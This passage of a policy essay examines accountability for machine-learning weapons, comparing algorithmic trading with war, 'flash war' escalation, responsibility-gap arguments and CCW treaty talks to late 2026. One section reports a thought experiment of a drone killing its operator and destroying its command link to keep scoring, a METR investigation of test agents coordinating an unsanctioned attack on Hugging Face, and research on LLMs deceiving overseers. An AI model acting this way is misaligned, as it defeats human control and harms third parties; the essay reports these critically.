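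A model may also optimise a measure that differs from the commander's intent. Suppose a commander wants rocket fire to stop, but the developers trained the model to identify as many launchers as possible. The easiest launchers to identify stand in the open, and many of those are burnt-out wrecks. The model can then score well while the army bombs wrecks and the rocket fire continues. More testing against the same measure would not reveal the mistake, and whoever chose the measure should explain it. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, note that it would be impossibly costly to foresee every situation and write it into the instructions.

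The model cannot supply the missing intent either. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* separates prediction, which machine learning does well, from judgement about what outcomes are worth. A weather model can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much someone minds getting wet. Managers in a business can often agree on what outcomes are worth, but in war, ministers, generals and allies may disagree about their aims, so the developers may have no settled intent to work from.

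Finally, conditions may differ from those in the training data. A model that passed honest tests in summer may fail once snow falls and the enemy hangs nets over the launchers. Scharre considers such brittleness manageable if users know the limits within which the system works. But people see a machine do one task well and assume it can do similar ones. Some drivers saw their cars keep to the lane, assumed the cars could drive safely in general, and died when the cars hit concrete barriers or parked fire engines. An inquiry would try to establish who deployed the model outside the conditions in which it had passed its tests, and whether anyone had told that person what those conditions were.

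Any of the three failures could kill a family in a van, and the wreckage would look the same in each case. To tell which one occurred, investigators need the test results, the training objective and a record of where the army used the model.

### The two domains compared

A trading firm that suspects one of these failures can compare its model's live results with its test results at the end of the trading day. The table shows why an armed force will often find this harder.

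| | Automated trading | Military systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the loss? | Chiefly the firm and its investors, though other traders can lose too | The force's own troops, but often civilians who had no say |
| How soon does an error show? | Often within minutes, since the firm's positions and cash reveal it | Perhaps never, if nobody examines the site |
| Does an opponent manipulate the inputs? | Sometimes, for profit and usually illegally | Routinely, and often lawfully |
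| Who can halt the activity? | The firm, its broker or the exchange | Each side can halt only its own systems, while it can still reach them |
| Who can audit? | A regulator with legal access to the records | Mainly the state's own investigators |
| How often does feedback arrive? | With every trade | Frequently in a long war, rarely in peacetime |

Perhaps the plainest difference is that manipulating a rival's inputs can lead to prosecution in a market but is often lawful in war. Cortney Weinbaum, a former intelligence officer at the RAND Corporation, describes trading programs that spoof their rivals. She expects hostile states to treat American intelligence software similarly, by working out what it collects and feeding it false signs. IHL permits decoys, camouflage and misinformation, although it forbids fighters to pose as civilians in order to kill. A military model therefore has to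 work against opponents who may lawfully deceive it and who will try new tricks once the old ones fail.

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* makes the wider comparison using a list of conditions that make a task suitable for machine learning, drawn up by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. Trading meets several of them. It has large sets of digital examples, profit gives clear feedback, and a wrong prediction is usually tolerable. War has fewer comparable examples and more disputed goals, and armed forces tend to measure their own activity instead of progress towards those goals. Another condition is that the task should not change quickly. If AI speeds up war, as its advocates expect, it will undermine that condition.

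Two other items on the list bear on accountability. Machine learning suits tasks that don't require a detailed explanation of each decision, but commanders expect explanations from their staff, and controversial decisions can end in a court martial. Machine learning also requires some tolerance of error. According to the article, war fits this condition better, because commanders accept that some bombs will miss. However, the people those bombs hit are usually not the commanders who accepted the error.

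The contrast between orderly markets and chaotic war can be overstated. Markets change abruptly, as owners of trading models have found, and some military work, such as supply and administration, is stable enough for automation. Scharre thinks that an army in a conflict like the one in Ukraine could test a system and collect good data, whereas a peacetime army has to guess what its enemy will do. Even in wartime, though, a drone's camera may show that a vehicle burned without showing who was inside, so developers can collect data on thousands of hits and still learn little about harm to civilians.

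### Whose losses count

Dowding and Taylor call the harm an algorithm does to its users an "internality" and the harm it does to people who had no part in choosing it an "externality". When a police force relies on biased crime records, for example, the people it wrongly targets suffer most of the harm.

In trading, much of the harm from an error falls on the firm that made it. Knight Capital's faulty router ruined the company, and every other firm with a router could see why it should check its own. Self-interest did not prevent the accident, and it does little to limit harm to the market as a whole, but it gives managers a reason to look for errors even without pressure from a regulator.

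Armed forces also have their own interest in reliable systems. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft after their crews trusted the system's identification too much. Altmann and Sauer observe that the fear of such accidents happening too fast for anyone to intervene gives armed forces a reason to keep people in the decision chain. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article mainly about nuclear weapons, makes the general point that militaries want their systems to work. American forces have been slow to adopt AI partly because they doubt they can fully validate it.

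However, a weapon can serve the army well and still harm people near the target. Suppose the army with the launcher problem puts its model into a loitering munition and lowers the confidence threshold for an attack. Over a month, the munitions destroy 20 more launchers but also hit eight vans, killing two civilians in each. If a munition costs $100,000, the army has wasted $800,000 on the vans, which it may well consider a good price for destroying 20 more launchers. This calculation leaves out the 16 deaths unless somebody includes them.

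The law obliges commanders to try to prevent civilian deaths, and many would do so anyway. Such deaths can also drive away a government's allies or turn a population against it. But these pressures depend on people's consciences or on somebody finding out about the deaths, and the army controls much of the evidence. A trading firm that loses $460 million bears the loss itself, so it has a reason to prevent such losses even without a conscience or an outside investigation. This is the most important way in which trading is a poor guide to war, where no loss falls automatically on the party that could have prevented the harm.

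It also weakens the remedy that Dowding and Taylor propose. They want institutions that help users choose well, such as competing suppliers, product reviews, auditors and certificates, rather than an attempt to make every algorithm understandable. A passenger similarly relies on aviation rules without understanding the aircraft. An army could use these institutions to choose a better weapon for its own purposes, but the people in the vans are not customers and cannot switch suppliers. Independent certification could still help them if the certifier tested for harm to civilians as well as for military performance. This might be practical, because a pass or a fail can convey an expert's judgement without disclosing how the weapon works.

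### From the flash crash to a "flash war"

Altmann and Sauer fear that opposing weapons could react to one another as trading programs did in the flash crash of May 2010. They imagine two hostile swarms of autonomous drones close together during a political crisis. The software on one side mistakes a glint of sunlight for the flame of a rocket. It has a fraction of a second to respond and may lose its swarm if it waits, so it attacks. The other swarm detects a real attack and fires back.

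A little arithmetic shows why neither side could rule this out beforehand. Suppose that side A's software answers every attack with *a* times the force it detects, and side B's software with *b* times. One full exchange then multiplies the violence by

*a* × *b*

If *a* is 1.5 and *b* is 0.6, the product is 0.9 and the fighting dies down. If *b* is 0.8, the product is 1.2, and after ten exchanges the violence is more than six times as great. Side A can test its own software as often as it likes, but the outcome also depends on *b*, which side B keeps secret and can change overnight. Real systems would not follow such a simple rule, which makes prediction even harder.

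Civilian programs have gotten out of control like this. In April 2011, two Amazon booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook was listed at $23.7 million. Nobody bought it, and one of the sellers eventually stepped in.

The futures exchange could interrupt the flash crash because every trader had to use the exchange and obey its rules. States at war have no such authority above them, and Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy (2018) that "battlefields lack these fail-safes". The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a military circuit breaker that would automatically restrict what AI systems may do once a conflict passes a set level of intensity. A state could build this into its own weapons, but an enemy that discovered the level could deliberately escalate past it so that the state's weapons stood down in the middle of an attack. A state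 that foresaw this might set the level too high to matter, unless it had an agreement with the enemy and some way to verify compliance.

During the Cold War, missile flight times gave people some time to check a warning, as a circuit breaker does in a market. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, knew that the system was new, thought five missiles an implausibly small attack, and called the radar stations, which had detected nothing. He later said that he had put the odds of a real attack at about even, but he correctly reported a malfunction. Missiles take 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, so he had time to call the radar stations. He would not have had that time in an encounter between drones a kilometre apart.

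The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence that it could start a war is thin. Scharre concedes in the 80,000 Hours interview that there aren't really any historical examples of accidental wars. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that leaders dislike limiting their own options, particularly over escalation, and that armed forces are increasingly aware of what algorithms get wrong. On this view, the danger is greatest early on, when people trust a new technology too much. The article acknowledges that nobody yet has the evidence to settle the matter. Its reasoning is strongest for nuclear weapons, which leaders are least willing to give up control over, and a navy may be less careful with a swarm of cheap boats.

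Physical limits also weaken the analogy with markets. A trading program can send another thousand orders at almost no cost, whereas a drone that has exploded must be replaced, and the replacement has to travel. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre, summarises his view as follows: logistics slow physical warfare, while cyberwarfare already moves at machine speed. Runaway exchanges should therefore occur mainly in cyberspace, or where opposing forces are already within range of each other. Altmann and Sauer also limit their claim to conflicts where both sides have autonomous weapons, which excludes many of the conflicts in which states have used drones so far.

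These weapons may discourage escalation in one way and encourage it in another, and nobody can say in general which effect is larger. The Forge's *Autonomous and Automated Weapon Systems* reports proponents' argument that they are not escalatory because they put fewer soldiers at risk. A government that has lost a drone may feel less need to retaliate than one that has lost a pilot. But it may also be more willing to send a drone where it would never have sent a pilot.

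A short, violent exchange that neither government ordered seems a realistic danger, but a whole war that begins this way remains speculation. Even for the short exchange, responsibility would be hard to assign, because each side could show that its weapons had worked as intended and that it had answered an attack. Investigators could still find the person on their own side who chose the rule of response and ask why it was 1.5, but they would have no power to question the other side about its 0.8.

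### Whether software can have aims of its own

The word "agent" causes some of the confusion here. To an economist, an agent is anyone or anything that carries out a delegated task. In the law of agency, as Gabison and Xian explain, both parties have to agree to the relationship, which software cannot do. Engineers use the word for a program that carries out a series of steps by itself, often steps chosen by a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots. Philosophers usually mean a being that acts on purposes of its own. Targeting software is clearly an agent in the economist's sense, but that doesn't show that it has purposes of its own.

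Lawyers have a related dispute about whether autonomous weapons "decide" anything. Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics misuse the word, because their moral objection to machine killing assumes that the weapon makes a decision. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to Heller, argues that such weapons deserve scrutiny even if they do not decide as a human does, because they change what is left for human decision-makers to do. This seems right, since an officer who once picked each target now picks an area and an hour, whatever we call the software's part. But Heller's point is also useful to anyone seeking accountability, because if the weapon decided nothing, then a person did, and a general cannot end an inquiry by blaming the machine.

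A widely repeated story from 2023 that seemed to show a machine with a will of its own was a thought experiment, according to the officer who told it. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was responsible for AI testing in the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. When its operator refused permission for some attacks, the drone killed the operator, because the refusals kept it from earning points. After its trainers taught it not to do that, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to give it orders. Newspapers reported this as a real simulation. Hamilton then said that he had misspoken and that the Air Force had never run it, though he thought the outcome plausible.

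The story of a drone that attacks its operator is quite a good thought experiment. Even without hatred or a wish to be free, the drone could attack him if it had a badly chosen score, some way to learn that he affects the score, and the means to do it. Most targeting software has no way to learn that its operator affects its score. A classifier that labels vehicles, for example, has no representation of its operator and no plan that he could obstruct. The story is therefore a poor guide to the systems that armies mostly use. It fits better with software that plans, experiments and learns what gets in its way.

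Like Hamilton's imaginary drone, real software has gone beyond what the people in charge had sanctioned, although not in a weapon. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns agents that OpenAI was running in a test of their hacking skills. Over several days, the agents used a message board that nobody had sanctioned to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices investigating.

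The resemblance is limited because these were general-purpose agents in a civilian evaluation. Their behavior is weak evidence about a munition that can only classify vehicles and dive at them, but it is more relevant to armed forces that want LLM agents to plan operations or conduct cyberattacks. Gabison and Xian list reasons to doubt that such agents have stable goals at all: they may behave differently when someone rewords an instruction, get distracted by irrelevant information and lose track of long tasks. They also cite research in which LLMs deceived the people overseeing them or pretended to share their goals. An agent with unstable goals may be no safer for a commander than one that consistently pursues its own, because neither reliably does what the commander asked.

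One can therefore speak of a system's aims when this helps to predict its behavior, as when a chess player says the computer wants the bishop. But those aims came from an objective people chose and training people ran, even if nobody foresaw the result. An investigator still has to find those people and ask what they tested, what they noticed and why they let the system continue.

### Which lessons transfer

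Fixed limits outside the model transfer almost completely. Just as a firm can cap a trading program's spending, a separate program can confine a weapon to an area, a period and a number of attacks, and nobody has to understand the weapon's classifier for this to work. Nor does it require the enemy's cooperation. Such a limit prevents a malfunction from lasting 45 minutes, as Knight's did. But it cannot make the first attack lawful, and the first attack may be the one that matters, because nobody can reverse it the way a firm might sell shares it bought by mistake.

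In military systems too, investigators should look for ordinary carelessness, of the kind that ruined Knight, before they blame the model's opacity. Borch's finding that models become riskier when conditions shift dramatically also applies to war, probably more strongly, because an enemy has a strong incentive to cause such shifts.

Testing, kill switches and audits partly carry over to military systems. A firm can try a strategy with small sums and increase them as results come in, but an army with no current enemy gets few realistic results, and an enemy will adapt to whatever it sees. A kill switch needs a working connection. Tyler Capital lost part of its view of its own trading system because of a ship's anchor, and an army has to expect deliberate jamming. Autonomous weapons are also attractive partly because they can work without a link. A weapon that shuts itself down at a fixed time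 is therefore safer than one that waits for a signal to stop. Armed forces can keep records as detailed as any broker's, but few outsiders can demand to see them, as a financial regulator can with a broker's.

Three things that help to discipline trading have no real military counterpart. No institution can suspend both sides of a war at once, as an exchange can suspend trading. Dissatisfied users can push suppliers to improve, but the civilians a weapon endangers are not its users. And an armed force does not automatically suffer the losses it causes others. Courts, legislatures, allies or treaties would have to supply the pressure that a trading firm gets from its own losses, and they can do so only if what happened becomes known.

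## The case for prohibition, and how far treaty talks have got

Many supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons argue that outside pressure would come too late, because by the time a court or a parliament learned what had happened, there might be nobody it could fairly blame. Philosophers worked out most of this argument before armed forces put much machine learning into weapons. It has since reached the treaty talks in Geneva, where some states want new rules to close what they see as accountability gaps.

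### Why nobody might be to blame

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), an article about learning machines in general, including a robot pet and a program that diagnoses lung cancer. He starts from the familiar condition that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently in light of them. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets this condition. The owner is to blame if she ignores the manual, and the manufacturer is to blame if the machine does something the manual rules out.

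Now suppose that a robot pet learns from experience that running gets it more attention, and one day it runs into a toddler. Nobody wrote a rule telling it to do this, and nobody could have found the behaviour by reading its weights. Matthias adds that a machine which learns by trial and error has to make errors, so a more careful programmer could not have prevented all of its mistakes. The programmer has given up part of her control to the environment in which the machine learns. If neither she nor the owner could predict what the machine would do, neither controlled it, and Matthias concludes that neither can fairly be blamed.

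He did not ask for a ban, because he thought it unrealistic to expect society to give up learning machines. Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) added the premise that a case for prohibition needs, which is that it is wrong to fight a war by means that leave nobody responsible for wrongful deaths. Sparrow's reason is that soldiers owe respect even to the enemies they may kill. They must at least recognize that each life matters enough for someone to answer for its loss, and he argues that an army that kills without this recognition treats people as vermin.

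Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned but has acted for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. If the programmer warned the army that the system could attack the wrong people, the army accepted that risk. A system that really makes choices can also make ones its programmer neither predicted nor encouraged, and blaming her for those would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commander sent the aircraft, but her order did not determine whom it attacked, and the more the aircraft chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame her.

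The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow thinks we can hold someone responsible only if we could also punish them, and he doubts anyone could punish a thing that cannot suffer. A machine that could suffer would not solve the problem, because it would matter morally, and an army would gain little by sending it to die in a soldier's place. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their officers to control them fully but are too immature to be blamed themselves.

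The aircraft in this story is very different from most weapons that use machine learning today. It weighs reasons for killing prisoners, whereas a classifier that labels a bus as a tank has only misclassified an image. The comparison with grown-up children does not fit a classifier, whose developer looks more like an engineer whose part has failed. Matthias's premise assumes less and fits better, since nobody may have been able to predict the error. But even his argument is somewhat weaker if the developers fix the weights before deployment, because the army can then test the exact version it will use. The argument applies most fully to a weapon that keeps learning in the field.

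### The legal version

In *Mind the Gap* (2015), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic make a similar argument about courts. They begin with criminal law, which generally requires a guilty mind as well as a guilty act. A weapon has no guilty mind. A commander who deliberately uses one to kill civilians commits a crime, and a reckless commander may too, but *Mind the Gap* treats these as easy cases compared with that of a commander who reasonably expected the weapon to work.

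Prosecutors might then turn to command responsibility, under which a superior is liable for subordinates' crimes that she knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. The report finds obstacles to every part of this test. A weapon cannot commit a crime, so the superior has no subordinate's crime to answer for. She may also have had no warning of the attack and no time to stop it, and she cannot punish the weapon afterwards.

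The victims could also sue for damages. But American law gives the armed forces and their contractors broad immunity from suits over combat, and a claim against the manufacturer usually requires proof of a defect, which is difficult and expensive to get for a complex system. A family in a war zone would have to sue in a foreign court. A scheme that paid families without proof of fault would avoid these difficulties, but *Mind the Gap* objects that money alone would not express condemnation or deter anyone. It therefore recommends a ban on the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons.

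Most of these obstacles come from current law, which legislatures can change. A parliament could, for example, make it an offence to field a weapon without adequate tests, or lift a contractor's immunity. By itself, a gap in the law therefore supports a better law as much as a ban. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic answer that it would arguably be unfair to convict an operator for something she could not foresee. But this is Matthias's premise again, so the legal argument is only as strong as the moral one.

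### Bridges, orders and recklessness

In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller deny that somebody must be responsible for every wrongful death. They compare weapons with other engineered products. Engineers build bridges to a tolerance, a level of risk that society accepts, and if an extraordinary storm brings one down, there may be nobody to blame. Few people would conclude that building bridges is wrong. Simpson and Müller instead judge a weapon by whether it distributes risk fairly. Roughly, using it to spare soldiers is permissible only if it exposes civilians to no more danger than a human force would. Governments would have a duty to set the tolerance and make manufacturers meet it.

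Suppose, for example, that human crews wrongly hit civilians in five strikes out of 100 and an autonomous weapon does so in three. Somebody may be to blame for each of the five human errors and nobody for the weapon's three. If the army keeps its human crews for that reason, it makes two more wrongful strikes in every 100. It would be hard to justify those strikes to the victims by saying that someone can be blamed for them.

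Sparrow's defenders can reply that people who cross a bridge benefit from it and can usually vote for the government that decides what risk of failure is acceptable, while civilians under attack can't vote for the enemy's government. The comparison also depends on error rates that armed forces mostly don't know and that an enemy can change. Simpson and Müller still seem right in principle that a weapon that met their condition would be hard to forbid merely because some of its victims had nobody to blame. A government that relies on their argument ought to show that its own weapon meets the condition.

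Johannes Himmelreich disputes a different premise in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019). Matthias and Sparrow assume that a commander has no control over what an autonomous weapon does, and Himmelreich thinks this sets the standard for control too high. In his view, she has the kind of control that responsibility requires if, across a range of circumstances, the weapon does harm when she gives the order and not otherwise, even though she does not pick the target. Superiors have always had this kind of control over subordinates.

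Himmelreich's argument deals only with control, but Matthias's condition also requires knowledge. A woman who lends her car to a careful friend controls whether he drives it, but we don't blame her if he unexpectedly runs someone over. We blame the friend, if anyone, and with the weapon there is nobody in the friend's position. So Himmelreich's argument shows that it is right to question the commander, but whether she deserves blame still depends on what she could have foreseen.

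A simpler reply is that the commander is to blame precisely because the weapon is unpredictable. If she knows that she cannot tell what it will attack and launches it into a town anyway, she is reckless, like someone who fires into a crowd without aiming. She is reckless even if she could not foresee which bus it would hit. This seems right for a wildly unpredictable weapon, and *Mind the Gap* itself allows that a reckless commander may be guilty.

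It works less well for a weapon that is nearly always right. Suppose that the weapon attacks something unlawful once in 1,000 launches and that the errors are independent of each other. No single launch looks reckless. Over 1,000 launches, though, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63 per cent. The army as a whole can foresee that it will probably kill somebody wrongly, while each commander can truthfully say that her own launch was very unlikely to. Any blame then belongs mainly to the people who approved the weapon for use on that scale. They may each have relied on somebody else's assurances, so that each deserves only a little.

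An inquiry could still hold all of them to account for the tests they skipped or the records they failed to keep, as the SEC did with Knight Capital over its missing controls. The responsibility-gap argument therefore supports less than its proponents often want. It is a good reason not to use weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate, but a much weaker reason not to use a weapon that fires only at radar transmitters in a known area.

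### What the Red Cross would ban

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in promoting IHL, takes a similar position. Since 2021 it has recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and restrict where, for how long, in what situations and against what types of target all others may be used. It also wants people to be able to supervise these other weapons and deactivate them in time.

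The first ban covers the cases in which the responsibility gap is most plausible. It also makes a later inquiry easier, because investigators would only have to show that a commander used a weapon whose effects nobody could adequately anticipate, not that she could have foreseen the death of a particular family. They would still need more evidence about the weapon than its wreckage.

The ICRC gives different reasons for banning weapons that target people. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon could attack people by itself without a significant risk of breaking the law. Soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering are protected from attack, as civilians are, and a weapon would have to recognise them. The ICRC also fears that police forces might adopt such weapons, or that armed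 groups and criminals might obtain them. Its proposed clause would forbid any autonomous weapon that can be set off by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person.

For the remaining weapons, the ICRC wants to allow attacks only on things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to transport soldiers. The bus may be a lawful target while the soldiers are using it, but it becomes civilian again as soon as the army returns it, and a weapon that identifies the bus only by its appearance cannot detect that change. A tank's status does not change in this way, so the restriction would prevent many errors without anyone having to understand the classifier, although it would not help if the classifier misclassified the bus as a tank.

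### From the first drafts to December 2025

Countries have discussed these ideas mainly under the CCW. Its parties agreed in 2013 to hold informal meetings on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Ten years later they asked the Group of Governmental Experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The convention has 128 parties. Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder* says the group works by consensus, so every state must agree to any language in its report.

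The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, held 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 and kept revising a single draft, the rolling text. The July 2024 version extended the definition of an autonomous weapon to systems that need "only nominal human input after activation", a change that mattered a good deal for accountability. Article 36 (2024), a British campaign group named after the rule on weapons reviews, welcomed this as a way to prevent loopholes.

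By December 2025 the definition no longer included the provision. The July 2024 wording might have covered the hypothetical tool that labelled a bus as an armoured vehicle, because the officer who approved the strike within seconds arguably gave only nominal input. The December wording covers only weapons that act without an operator's intervention, so a government could argue that the tool falls outside it because a human intervened.

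The December draft from the GGE on LAWS has a separate part on accountability. It rules out any transfer of responsibility to machines and requires states to "ensure individual accountability" in accordance with their obligations under IHL, partly through a responsible human chain of command. States "should" provide understandable interfaces, guidance and training, but they "must" have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may have broken the law.

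The choice between "must" and "should" is deliberate. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that some observers at a January meeting objected because the draft presented legal reviews, testing and training as recommendations. In March, Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed the measures on interfaces and training because they help users understand how a system works. But the accountability part of the draft does not explicitly require a record of what a weapon did or who set its limits. The investigations are also internal, so an army could comply fully without telling outsiders what it found.

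### Four words in the final report

After the final report was adopted, Human Rights Watch complained that the report no longer mentioned predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The complaint is correct compared with that summer's drafts, but these words had already disappeared once before.

An early version of the rolling text called on states to make the effects of these weapons "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for their use. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) noted in January that this sentence had been removed, and it is absent from the December draft. That draft requires only that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects. This partly covers predictability but not traceability, since an officer can correctly anticipate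 an attack's effects and still leave no record of the attack.

The chair issued another rolling text on 5 June 2026 and a draft final report on 7 July, according to the document list of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The draft report again includes all four requirements, which the ICRC's working paper places in paragraph 39(c). The ICRC asks states to keep them, and Human Rights Watch made the same request on 1 September.

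Two days later, the chair told the group that some delegations did not regard the terms in paragraph 39 as agreed terms of IHL and thought that states would interpret them differently. He kept the terms and added a clarification, because the paragraph was very important to many other delegations, as the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows. But on Friday 4 September the group stopped the clock so that it could continue past its deadline, and that night it adopted a report without the four words.

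The table follows this and other changes through the drafts.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Drafts of July to 3 September 2026 | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Absent | Present | Removed |
| Ethical considerations | States should ensure "due regard" for them | Present | Removed |
| Design and development | Prohibitions and measures also apply at these stages | Present | References removed |
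| Making or transferring weapons that nobody can use lawfully | Forbidden, with an exception for training and countermeasures | In the July draft, but the chair removed it on 3 September | Absent |
| Law with which human control must ensure compliance | International law, "in particular IHL" | The same, in substance | IHL only, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Name for the human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Human judgement and control", then "control and human judgment" | "Control and human judgment" |

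Consensus negotiations can lose a rule that nearly everyone claims to accept, as happened with the rule on manufacture. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. The chair feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already had, so he removed the whole paragraph and left the matter to possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal.

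The changed name for the human role could affect whether control must be human. Human Rights Watch had strongly recommended that the text link "human" to both judgement and control, because a government might otherwise claim that software exercised the control. Greece preferred the older wording but accepted the new one because, in its view, the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Italy later explained that they may do so directly or indirectly, which could include an officer who only sets limits in advance.

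Human Rights Watch says that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes to provisions that had wide support. Austria complained of important deletions and last-minute changes by "a few delegations" that it did not name. Turkey was unusually open about what it wanted. According to the United Nations' transcript, it asked the group on the last afternoon to record that nothing in the report required it to share source code or training data, and that each "must" only restated a state's existing duties. Turkey did not mention traceability there, but an investigator tracing a wrongful attack might well need both the code and the data.

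The adopted report still contains more than the group had ever agreed before. Its definition is based on what a weapon can do rather than what it was designed to do. The chair also recorded how the group understood a difficult case. If officers identify a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation, a weapon that attacks only that group apparently falls outside the definition. The definition does cover a weapon that is given a category, such as "tanks", and finds the individual targets itself.

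The report also keeps prohibitions, a requirement for control and human judgement, and measures on responsibility and accountability. On 3 September the chair had cut what seems to have been the paragraph on internal investigations to "the essence", so that it did not interfere in states' internal affairs. At a preparatory meeting the following week, France said the subjects still missing from the report included the practical implementation of accountability, reviews of modified weapons and technical details of testing. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the transcript of that meeting, also shows the United States asking for more time to discuss when states should review modifications. The lack of provisions on such reviews is a serious omission for machine learning, because a software update can change what a weapon attacks without changing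 anything an inspector could see. The December draft had asked for a new review after any modification that significantly affected how the weapon selected its targets.

### Two more years

The CCW's Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on Saturday 21 November. It gave the expert group two more years, this time to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, A News reports, although the UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Nicole van Rooijen, director of Stop Killer Robots, said the delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk", according to News's *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

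The new mandate is slightly stronger than the old one because the group now has to produce an instrument, not just its elements. But that instrument could be a political declaration, and the group may not agree on one at all. In September, Austria warned that another mandate for discussion would settle nothing, and Switzerland said much the same. India wanted more time for deliberation, and the United States asked for a mandate of several years with more sessions. Both seem to have got more of what they wanted than Austria did.

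Support for a treaty grew quickly during the last year of the talks. In September 2025, 42 states jointly called for a move to negotiations, at the session described in Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Human Rights Watch counted 76 in September, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the count at 98 halfway through the Review Conference. All these counts come from campaigners, and the last is of states that support a binding instrument, which is not quite the same as being ready to negotiate on a particular draft.

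The votes in the UN General Assembly were more lopsided. The Assembly's resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), adopted on 1 December 2025, called on the CCW's parties to complete the set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". In the earlier vote in the First Committee, where all UN members consider disarmament, 156 states supported the resolution and five opposed it, including Russia and the United States. In October 2026, the committee approved a new resolution, which the ICRC describes as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument.

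Support for a ban is weaker than these figures suggest. Neither resolution is binding, and the 2025 text does not call for a binding treaty. A government can vote for future negotiations and then argue for a weak result or for delay. Still, the figures show that few states oppose the whole idea.

Those few include some of the most important military powers. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. It also claimed that autonomous weapons could have humanitarian advantages. Turkey said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty. The United States and Russia both argue that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters article that ThePrint carried in March 2026. In the same article, the chair summarised the opposing argument that IHL binds states and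 individuals, so new rules must close the gaps that result when a machine selects the target.

China's position is harder to classify. It welcomed the September report and said it supported developing rules within the convention, but asked only for a mutually acceptable mandate. Britain, Japan and South Korea also praised the report without calling for a binding treaty at that meeting. France said it could accept a mandate to negotiate but would work towards whatever everyone could agree on. Liu and Harjani (2026), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, attribute the division to geopolitical tensions and the interests of defence industries, so better arguments about moral responsibility may not change many votes.

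Supporters of a treaty could try to get around the opposition. Panama mentioned Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference to consider a new protocol. The 70 parties in favour of negotiations may be enough, but the conference would probably still decide by consensus, as is customary. Supporters could also negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia has said that moving the subject to another forum would be counterproductive, and South Africa, which wants negotiations, also prefers to stay in the CCW.

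The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaties on mines and cluster munitions. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could be far stricter than anything these countries would accept in Geneva, and it might discourage other countries from buying such weapons. But it would not bind a state that refused to join, and the family of anyone killed by that state's weapons would have to rely on existing law.

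## The case that existing law and the chain of command suffice

Several governments think existing law provides enough accountability when militaries use opaque machine-learning systems. In their view, international humanitarian law already applies to every weapon and an officer always decides to use it, so courts and commanders can hold that officer responsible as if she had fired a rifle. Existing law will also govern any strike in the next few years, whatever negotiators in Geneva eventually agree on.

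### What its defenders claim

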